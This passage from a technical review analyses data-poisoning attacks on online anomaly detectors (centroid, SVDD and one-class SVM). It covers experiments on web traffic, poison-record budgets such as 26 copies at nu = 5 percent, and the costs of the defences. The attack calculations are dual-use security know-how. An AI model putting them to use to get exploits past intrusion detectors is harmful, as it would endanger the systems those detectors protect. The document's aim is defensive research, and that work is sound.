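### Attacks on real web traffic

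Kloft and Laskov tested the theory on requests to a web server at Fraunhofer FIRST, a German research institute. They recorded 145,069 requests over ten days and drew 2,950 at random as normal data. For attacks, they used 69 instances from 20 classes of exploit in Metasploit, a security-testing toolkit. They rewrote details such as web addresses in the attacks to match the normal requests, so that the detector could not use those details to recognise an attack.

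The features were counts of every three-byte sequence, scaled so that long and short requests were comparable. There are about 16.8 million possible sequences, but about 250 directions captured 99 percent of the variation among 1,000 requests. In theory, that is still enough dimensions for the attack on the nearest-out rule to work well.

In practice the attacker also has to produce a request that a server will accept. A point on the boundary is a list of byte-sequence counts, and there may be no string of bytes with exactly those counts. Finding the string with the closest counts is NP-hard, so Kloft and Laskov join pieces of normal requests in roughly the right proportions. The attacker can hide the result in a part of the request that the server ignores, such as the body of a request type that doesn't need one. Requests built this way can become conspicuously long.

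The first experiment gave the attacker full control of the incoming data. The window held 250 requests, the radius allowed 0.1 percent false alarms, and the detector removed the nearest record each time. All 20 exploits tested succeeded after the attacker overwrote between 2 and 35 percent of the window, or 5 to about 88 requests. The centre moved about half as fast as the average-out formula predicts, which Kloft and Laskov attribute to the approximations needed to build real requests.

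The attacks succeeded so quickly because the targets were close to the boundary. In a second experiment with 1,000 training requests, each exploit class's typical distance from the boundary was between 0.058 and 0.179 radii. At these distances, a detector that never discards old data offers almost no more protection than average-out. By the formulas above, an attack on the farthest class would need 196 poison points against such a detector and 179 against average-out.

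The attacker's share is a more serious obstacle. To reach a target at distance D, the attacker needs a share φ of at least D/(1 + D), which follows from solving D = φ/(1 − φ) for φ. The table shows this minimum for 5 of the 20 classes.

| Exploit class | Distance from boundary, in radii | Smallest share needed |
|---|---|---|
| ALT-N WebAdmin overflow | 0.058 | 5.5% |
| AWStats ConfigDir execution | 0.067 | 6.3% |
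| PHP include | 0.097 | 8.8% |
| HTTP tunnel | 0.160 | 13.8% |
| IIS 5.0 WebDAV exploit | 0.179 | 15.2% |

The text of the longer paper summarises the results as 5 to 20 percent, but no class needed more than 15.2 percent. *Online Anomaly Detection under Adversarial Impact* (Kloft and Laskov, 2010), the conference version, correctly gives 5 to 15 percent.

They then checked the two extreme cases by simulating the attack against average-out. The attack succeeded with 16 percent of the traffic and failed with 14 percent for the WebDAV exploit, and succeeded with 6 percent and failed with 4.5 percent for the WebAdmin overflow. Both pairs of results closely bracket the prediction, even though the formula ignores almost everything about the data.

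These figures leave little safety margin. The distances are medians for each class, so some instances may be closer. An attacker with 5 percent of the traffic can expect to drag the detector 0.053 radii, just short of the nearest class's median distance of 0.058. With a ceiling of 0.5 percent, the limit rises to almost exactly 0.058, and with 1 percent it is 0.063, which no longer rules that attack out.

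### What each defence costs

Lengthening the training window is the easiest defence to adopt. Doubling the window doubles the number of poison points an attacker needs and makes the centre fluctuate less. However, the detector then takes twice as long to adapt when normal traffic changes, and it raises false alarms in the meantime. A longer window also gives no lasting protection against a patient attacker.

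Limiting the attacker's share lowers the final displacement. Kloft and Laskov mostly treat the share as determined by the site, since supplying 15 percent of the traffic on a busy site would take a lot of resources. They warn that relying on this alone is too passive. An operator could enforce a limit by capping how many training records come from any one address or customer. With a cap of 1 percent per source, the attacker would need six sources to reach the nearest exploit. A botnet has far more than six, so the cap's effectiveness depends on how well the operator can tell sources apart. The cap also means that the detector learns less about legitimate heavy users and may flag them more often.

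The attacker's share has to stay low at quiet times too. An attacker who sends 100 requests an hour supplies 1 percent of the traffic when there are 9,900 normal requests an hour, but 17 percent when there are 500. Drawing the same number of training records from busy and quiet hours would therefore help the attacker.

Stopping updates when false alarms rise requires a sensible ceiling on the false-alarm rate. The detector rarely updates if the ceiling is too low, and the attack goes unnoticed if it is too high. At τ = 10 percent and φ = 5 percent, the limit is 0.17 radii, farther than 14 of the 20 exploit classes. To find a workable ceiling, Kloft and Laskov ran the WebDAV attack at different shares for 10,000 records each and tracked the false-alarm rate on 500 separate normal requests. They chose 0.5 percent, five times the initial rate.

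That is a small difference to measure, because 0.5 percent of 500 requests is two or three requests. They suggest storing new records for, say, 24 hours and estimating the rate before training on any of them. A day of their traffic, about 14,500 requests, would be enough to estimate a rate of 0.5 percent to within roughly 0.1 percentage points, but the detector would always be a day behind. Someone also has to determine which alarms are false. If the operator counts all alarms, an attacker can send obvious junk to stop the updates, then wait for the detector to become outdated.

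Slow attacks are also harder to notice. Nelson (2010), in *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments*, tested "Boiling Frog" poisoning on a different kind of network detector, which retrained every week. The attacker increased the amount of poison by 1, 2, 5 or 15 percent each week. At the two faster rates, the detector missed far more attacks within a few weeks. The slower rates took many weeks to do the same damage, and an operator who compares each week only with the one before could easily overlook them. It is better to compare the current centre with the original, clean one.

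Another option is to clean the new data before training. One method trains many small detectors on different parts of the earlier data and removes any new record that some of them flag as abnormal. Kloft and Laskov point out that an attacker who knows these detectors can send records that all of them classify as normal.

### What carries over to SVDD with a small ν

The formulas hold in any feature space because the proofs use only distances and dot products. With a Gaussian kernel, the ideal poison point usually does not correspond to any real record, so the formulas overestimate what the attacker can do, which is the safer error. Symmetry may also fail with this kernel. Kloft and Laskov write that the limits are still accurate in practice, but they ran their attack experiments with a linear kernel, so this is untested for the Gaussian kernel.

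If the operator discards flagged records before retraining, poison must also be accepted by SVDD to affect it, at any ν. This requirement comes from the update rule and doesn't depend on how the detector calculates its centre.

The numbers do not carry over to SVDD, because they depend on every record having the same weight. When ν is small, normal records well inside the sphere have zero weight and do not pull the centre back, while poison on or outside the boundary can have far more than its share of the weight. If 5 percent of the training records are poison, those records can have all the weight when ν is 0.05 or less. The limit of φ/(1 − φ) is therefore not guaranteed for the values of ν that people use.

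SVDD can also be harder to drag than a centroid. If C is fixed and no old records drop out, adding a record inside or on the sphere doesn't change the solution, because the new record can have zero weight. The same record would have moved a centroid. The attacker then has to wait until the clean records that hold the boundary in place leave the window, or until the operator retrains on flagged records. SVDD also recalculates its radius each time, which an attacker can exploit. Kloft and Laskov prevented this by keeping the radius fixed.

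More recently, *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (2025) derives robustness certificates for online learning that do not depend on one formula for the centre. It assumes the same kind of mixed data stream, in which each new point comes from the attacker with a fixed probability. The certificates hold against any attacker who watches the learner throughout and responds by choosing each poison point from a given set. To apply such a certificate to SVDD, an operator would have to include the changing weights and radius in the description of the learner.

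## Estimating what an attacker gains from knowing ν

Kloft and Laskov's limits do not hold for a detector with a small ν, so its operator needs another way to estimate the risk. Suppose the operator trains a new one-class SVM every month on the whole log, including records that the old detector flagged, and that an attacker can add records but not change or delete them. An attacker who knows ν and the approximate size of the log can work out the outlier budget, and from that how many added records it takes to change the detector's decisions.

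The counts below are original calculations from the dual, not published results. They start from a log of 1,000 clean records with ν = 5 percent, so at most 50 records can fall outside the boundary and no dual weight can exceed 0.02. The kernel is Gaussian, its width and the feature scaling stay fixed, and the operator uses the boundary that ν sets instead of a separate alarm threshold.

### Using up the outlier budget

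An attacker can fill the budget with extreme records, so that less of it is left for anything else. Each added record also raises the budget slightly, because the budget is a share of the whole log. With m extreme records it is 0.05 × (1,000 + m). If all of them fall outside the boundary, the number of original records that can still be outside is at most

50 − 0.95m.

| Extreme records added | Outlier budget | Original records that can still be outside |
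|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 |
| 10 | 50.5 | 40 |
| 25 | 51.25 | 26 |
| 40 | 52 | 12 |
| 50 | 52.5 | 2 |
| 53 | 52.65 | 0 |

Fifty-three extreme records exceed the whole budget, so the detector has to accept at least one of them. This follows from the ν-property alone.

The attacker gains a looser boundary around the original data. With 50 extreme records in the log, nearly every record the old detector rejected can fall inside the new boundary, including any real attacks already in that data. A new attack that resembles one of those attacks, or lies just beyond the edge of normal traffic, may then get through.

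The method does not work for a target point far from every training record. A training record's score includes its own weight, since its similarity to itself is 1. The target is not in the training data, so its score has no such term. If the clean records are practically identical and the 53 extreme ones are isolated, the threshold is 1/54, or about 0.019. Each extreme record reaches the threshold through its own weight, but a target unlike any training record scores 0, so the detector flags it.

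### Placing a tight group at the target

To get a remote target accepted, the attacker has to put training records near it. A tight group of records at the target can stay inside the boundary even when ν exceeds the contaminated share of the training data, so the attack can succeed with fewer records than it would take to fill the outlier budget.

Suppose again that the clean records are practically identical, and that the attacker adds m near-copies of the target point, which have no similarity to the clean records. The copies' total weight is at most m / (0.05 × (1,000 + m)), and the detector accepts them once this limit reaches one half. With 25 copies the limit is 0.488, so the copies score 0.488, the clean records score 0.512, and the detector rejects the copies. With 26 copies the limit is 0.507, so the copies and the clean records both score 0.5, and the detector accepts the target.

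The attacker therefore needs about half the outlier budget. The table gives the counts for other values of ν.

| ν | Extreme records that exceed the budget | Copies that get the target accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 11 | 6 |
| 2% | 21 | 11 |
| 5% | 53 | 26 |
| 10% | 112 | 53 |
| 20% | 251 | 112 |

Raising ν from 5 to 10 percent roughly doubles the attacker's work, but also the share of normal records that the detector may reject.

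Real clean records are never identical, which usually helps the attacker. If a detector trained on the clean records alone would have a threshold of 0.5 instead of 1, the attacker's copies need only a third of the total weight, and 17 copies are enough. At a threshold of 0.2, nine are enough. For a target with no similarity to normal traffic, an attacker therefore needs at most 26 copies at ν = 5 percent. The attacker may need more for a target close to normal traffic, because the copies also raise the scores of nearby normal records.

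### Adding records just inside the boundary

If the operator discards flagged records before retraining, the attacker can only add records that the current detector accepts.

Adding records strictly inside the boundary changes nothing if the software keeps C fixed, but if it keeps ν fixed, each new record raises n and lowers the cap of 1/(νn) on every weight. With ν = 0.05, going from 1,000 to 2,000 records lowers the cap from 0.02 to 0.01. Records outside the boundary were already at the cap, so their weights are halved, and the removed weight shifts to other records.

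Sparse but legitimate traffic suffers most. Suppose 30 of the 1,000 clean records are nightly backups that resemble one another and nothing else. Their weights can add up to 30 × 0.02 = 0.6, enough for the half share they need, so the detector accepts them. If 201 more records arrive in the main group, the backups' limit falls just below 0.5, and the detector flags every one of them. At a fixed C of 0.02, it would have gone on accepting them. (No attacker is necessary here. Ordinary growth in the main traffic has the same effect.)

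A simple example without a kernel shows how the weight is distributed among records. Suppose each record in the log has one measurement, and the values are spread evenly between −1 and 1. At ν = 5 percent, SVDD accepts values from −0.95 to 0.95 and rejects 25 records at each end. An attacker then adds 1,000 records at 0.94, just inside the upper boundary. After retraining, the added records have about a fifth of the total weight, and the detector accepts values from −0.90 to 0.94. It now rejects about 49 clean records at the lower end and 30 at the upper end.

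The attacker has doubled the size of the log for little gain. This has held one side of the boundary almost in place while the other side retreated, but the upper boundary has not moved outwards, so the model accepts no new targets. The main danger is that false alarms in the sparse regions lead the operator to lower ν or ignore alerts.

Fixing C prevents this, but makes the group attack easier on a growing log. At C = 0.02, an attacker can get a remote target accepted by adding 25 copies of it, regardless of the number of clean records. With ν fixed at 5 percent and 10,000 clean records, the attacker needs 257 copies.

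### How much poison Bhargava's attacks needed

In her Purdue University doctoral thesis, *Adversarial Anomaly Detection*, Bhargava (2019) measured how many records an attacker had to add to make a one-class SVM accept a chosen anomaly. She used five types of attack from the KDD Cup 1999 data, network traffic from the CICIDS2017 collection, credit-card fraud, thyroid records and Yahoo service metrics. She trained each detector on 700 distinct normal records and averaged the results over ten targets of each type. Choosing ν required labels, because she set it so that the detector flagged every target before the attack.

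One of her two methods searches for the poison records that most improve the target's score. The other adds records more extreme than the target, to use up the budget. She describes the second as an attack with limited knowledge, in which the attacker knows only the distribution of the data. But when she introduces the two methods, she assumes that the attacker knows the training data and the detector's parameters, and the formula for the second uses the trained hyperplane. We can therefore learn little from her results about an attacker who does not know ν.

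With a Gaussian kernel, the search needed an average of 4 poison records and the simpler method needed 6.3. Across all three kernels she tried, the search averaged 0.76 percent of the training data and the simpler method 1.22 percent. In a separate measurement with the Gaussian kernel, the share of poison at which every target of a given type got through ranged from 0.42 to 4.2 percent, depending on the type.

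The table compares the search results with the number of exact copies that would be enough in the simplified example with 700 clean records. The last two columns cover a defence she also tested.

| Target | ν | Poison records needed | Copies in the simplified example | Target caught by her defence | False-alarm rate, before attack → with defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit-card fraud | 1% | 2.4 | 4 | 90% | 1.1% → 2.0% |
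| Yahoo metrics | 1% | 3.3 | 4 | 60% | 0.9% → 2.0% |
| Thyroid | 1% | 5.0 | 4 | 70% | 1.0% → 2.2% |
| CICIDS2017 | 1% | 5.9 | 4 | 60% | 1.0% → 5.6% |
| KDD back | 2% | 2.7 | 8 | 90% | 1.2% → 4.1% |
| KDD neptune | 2% | 3.1 | 8 | 90% | 1.5% → 2.6% |
| KDD teardrop | 2% | 3.7 | 8 | 80% | 1.2% → 1.9% |
| KDD ipsweep | 2% | 4.2 | 8 | 90% | 1.6% → 2.7% |
| KDD nmap | 2% | 4.9 | 8 | 70% | 2.0% → 5.6% |

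The real attacks mostly needed fewer records than the simplified example, as expected when normal data are spread out. The two exceptions may be targets close to normal traffic, and her poison records did not have to be copies of the target. Half the outlier budget is therefore a rough scale, not a safe minimum.

Bhargava also varied ν and found that the attacker needed more records as ν rose, in line with the calculation above. But differences between targets matter at least as much. In the table, the attacker needed slightly fewer records on average for targets at ν = 2 percent than for those at 1 percent.

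The attack is hard to notice from false alarms, which usually fell slightly because the looser boundary admitted more normal records. On the credit-card data, the rate went from 1.1 to 0.8 percent. A rule that stops retraining when false alarms rise, as Kloft and Laskov proposed for the centroid detector, would not catch this. Nor, as she points out, would a filter that removes training records which reduce accuracy, since the poison appears to improve the detector. (Her table does show one large rise, from 1 to 5 percent on CICIDS2017, which she does not explain.)

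### What it costs to vote the poison out

Bhargava tried to dilute the poison by training ten detectors on random samples of the log, each 80 to 95 percent as large as the log, and letting them vote. Together, the detectors usually caught the target in no more than 30 percent of trials, because a handful of poison records is rarely missing from enough samples to change the result.

Her attack tends to place poison near the boundary, so she then changed the sampling to draw only 70 percent as many records as were in the group of 15 closest to it, and 99 percent as many as were in the rest of the log. With this change, the vote caught the target in 60 to 90 percent of trials. The false-alarm rate, averaged over the nine rows of the table, rose from 1.3 percent before the attack to 3.2 percent with the defence. On a network with 10,000 normal connections a day, that would mean about 190 more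 false alarms daily, including on days without an attack if the rate were the same then.

The result is also optimistic because she chose the sampling rates so that about four records near the boundary would drop out, the average number of poison records in her attacks. A real operator would not know that number, and an attacker who knew the rule could add more records or place some farther from the boundary.

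### Distorted anomalies and random projections

Weerasinghe, Erfani and colleagues (2019), in *Support vector machines resilient against training data integrity attacks*, studied a less precise attacker, who shifts real anomalies part of the way towards normal data before they enter the training set. They kept ν fixed, and distorted anomalies made up 5 percent of the training records.

Their defence draws many random projections of the data into fewer dimensions and keeps the one in which the training data are most compact relative to their distance from the origin. It then applies a transformation that approximates a Gaussian kernel and trains a linear one-class SVM on the result. They hope that the projection will hide much of the distortion and that the attacker, who does not know which projection the defender kept, cannot plan around it.

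*Novel Defenses Against Data Poisoning in Adversarial Machine Learning* (Weerasinghe, 2019) reports the shares of anomalies missed in tests of the method on pictures of handwritten digits, house numbers, and airplanes with trucks as the anomalies.

| Data | Attack | Standard one-class SVM | With projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | None | 9.7% | 7.9% |
| Airplanes and trucks | None | 21.0% | 21.2% |
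| House numbers | None | 29.0% | 28.1% |
| Handwritten digits | Distortion | 69.4% | 65.3% |
| Airplanes and trucks | Distortion | 97.0% | 83.5% |
| House numbers | Distortion | 90.0% | 79.0% |

The article's abstract reports the largest gain, 13.5 percentage points. The projection reduced misses by 3 to 11 points under two other attacks. The improvements are consistent, but the detector still misses 65 to 84 percent of distorted anomalies, so it offers little protection.

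Most of the misses probably occur because the anomalies in the attacked test sets were also distorted, not because the training data was poisoned. Distorted anomalies are hard to detect even for a detector trained on clean data. Weerasinghe and colleagues report that training on distorted data lowered the F1 score on these test sets by at most 1 percent compared with clean training. The projection therefore seems to help mainly against anomalies disguised at detection time.

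They also simulated hidden radio users among civilian traffic and used game theory to predict which settings the attacker and the defender would choose. They predicted that the defender would project the data to 40 percent of its original dimensions. The payoffs in Weerasinghe's thesis imply that the detector would then miss 45 percent of the attacks, the same as without a projection. The defender's gain came from a higher F1 score, 0.935 compared with 0.901.

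The mathematical guarantee is weak as well. It first appeared in Weerasinghe, Erfani and colleagues, in *Unsupervised Adversarial Anomaly Detection using One-Class Support Vector Machines*, an extended abstract from 2018. A shorter w tends to mean a wider margin between the data and the origin, so they limit the length that w would have had without the attack. It is at most the length observed under attack plus 1.5√r, where r is the number of projected dimensions. On the digit data, this limit was about 6 percent above the true length. But the dual weights in their formula sum to 1 and each projected feature lies between −1 and 1, so the length can never exceed √r, with or without an attack. The limit is true but gives no information about the attack. (The lengths they report, about 2,000 for 210 dimensions, must be on a different scale.)

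Both papers also wrongly call ν a lower bound on the fraction of outliers, when it is an upper bound.

### Filters fitted on clean and on poisoned data

Another option is to filter the log before training. A filter needs its own definition of normal, and its reliability depends heavily on whether the attacker could have altered the data behind that definition. The best evidence is on two-class models. *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (2012) noted that earlier poisoning research had covered only simple anomaly detectors, and much of the work since has been on classifiers.

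*Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (Steinhardt, Koh and Liang, 2017) compared both kinds of filter on a two-class SVM that distinguishes handwritten ones from sevens. The filters removed records too far from the centre of their class. The attacker added poison equal to 30 percent of the clean data, or about 23 percent of the final training set. When the filter used the true class centres, none of the attacks tested raised the error rate above 4 percent. When it estimated the centres from the poisoned data, the error rate reached 40 percent, because the poison moved the centres and the filter then accepted more extreme poison.

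Two other results qualify this. With no more than 5 percent poison, even the filter fitted on poisoned data protected the digit classifier. On film reviews described by 89,527 different words, poison equal to 3 percent of the clean data raised the error rate from 12 to 23 percent, even though the filter used the true centres. Steinhardt and colleagues suggest that so many irrelevant features give an attacker plenty of room to craft poison that the filter accepts.

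In *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) then attacked five filters fitted on the combined clean and poisoned data. Some filters scored records by their distance from the class centre, others by their nearest neighbours or by how badly a first model fitted them. Poison equal to 3 percent of the clean data raised a spam classifier's error rate from 3 to 24 percent. Older attacks, designed without defences in mind, failed against the same filters.

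The attacks succeeded partly by concentrating the poison in a few places, which defeats a nearest-neighbour filter just as repeated intrusions do. One-class detectors have the same weakness, as the 26 copies show. But the error rates do not apply to them, because the attackers' goals and information differ. Koh and colleagues could use labels to make a classifier wrong as often as possible, while someone attacking a one-class detector usually wants a particular anomaly accepted.

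The clean version of the filter is easy to set up for a one-class detector. The operator trains a detector on checked records, then uses it to screen each new batch. *Detection of Adversarial Training Examples in Poisoning Attacks through Anomaly Detection* (2018) tested such filters, including a one-class SVM without a kernel, to protect two-class models. It warns that the filter can itself be poisoned if its training data are not trustworthy. In the example with 1,000 records, such a filter would remove the 53 extreme records and the 26 copies if it flags records of those kinds, but it would let through poison just inside its boundary.

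Using the latest detector as the filter is less work, but the share of normal records accepted can shrink with each retraining. If every detector leaves out 5 percent of its training records, all at the edge, and learns only from what its predecessor accepted, the fifth detector accepts only about 77 percent of normal records. A fixed filter avoids this shrinking but goes out of date as traffic changes, so somebody has to keep checking new records. Searching the log for the best set of records to remove is not an easy alternative, because the exact problem is NP-complete.

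Recent work on one-class detectors has not settled how much a clean filter would help. Ozbek and colleagues come closest, but they gave all eleven detectors the same contaminated data and did not use ν to choose the attack records. The small losses of their one-class SVM therefore do not show how it would fare against an attacker who knows the outlier budget. *RoCA*, from 2025, calls the soft boundary too lenient to separate normal from abnormal records, but it tested only accidental contamination.

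### Keeping ν secret

An attacker who does not know ν can add more records. With 1,000 clean records, 53 copies are enough to get a remote target accepted at any ν up to 10 percent, and 112 are enough up to 20 percent. If ν is actually 5 percent, these are 27 and 86 more than the attacker would need if they knew it. The extra records could matter if each one is hard to produce or if a large group of copies would attract attention, but they hardly matter to an attacker who can send thousands of connections.

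ν is also difficult to hide. Many users keep a library default or a common value such as 0.01 or 0.05. Even without access to the software, someone who sees how often the detector flags ordinary traffic can make a fair guess, because the false-alarm rate is usually in the same region as ν. The operator cannot change ν at random to confuse an attacker without also changing the number of false alarms.

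Steinhardt and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the whole defence, because relying on secrecy is widely considered poor security practice and a determined attacker can often work out the details. Weerasinghe makes the same point in one chapter of the thesis, but the projection defence in the previous chapter depends partly on the attacker not knowing the projection. A random projection is a better secret than ν because there are far more possibilities and the defender can draw a new one at each retraining. But the experiments did not compare attackers who knew the projection with attackers who did not, so they do not show how much the secrecy helped.

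*An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning* (2019) uses a more dependable arrangement, in which the attacker knows the filter's rule and parameters but cannot alter the clean data used to set them. An operator can likewise protect the reference records instead of ν, and publish ν if necessary.

The operator can also use the attacker's calculation as a check. Before each retraining, the software can group nearly identical records and report any group larger than half the outlier budget, or 25 records for a log of 1,000 at ν = 5 percent. Some groups will be harmless, such as automatic status messages, and an analyst can approve those once. The check will miss poison that is spread out. In most of Bhargava's tests, fewer records than this limit were enough, so a lower limit is safer if analysts have time to look at more groups.
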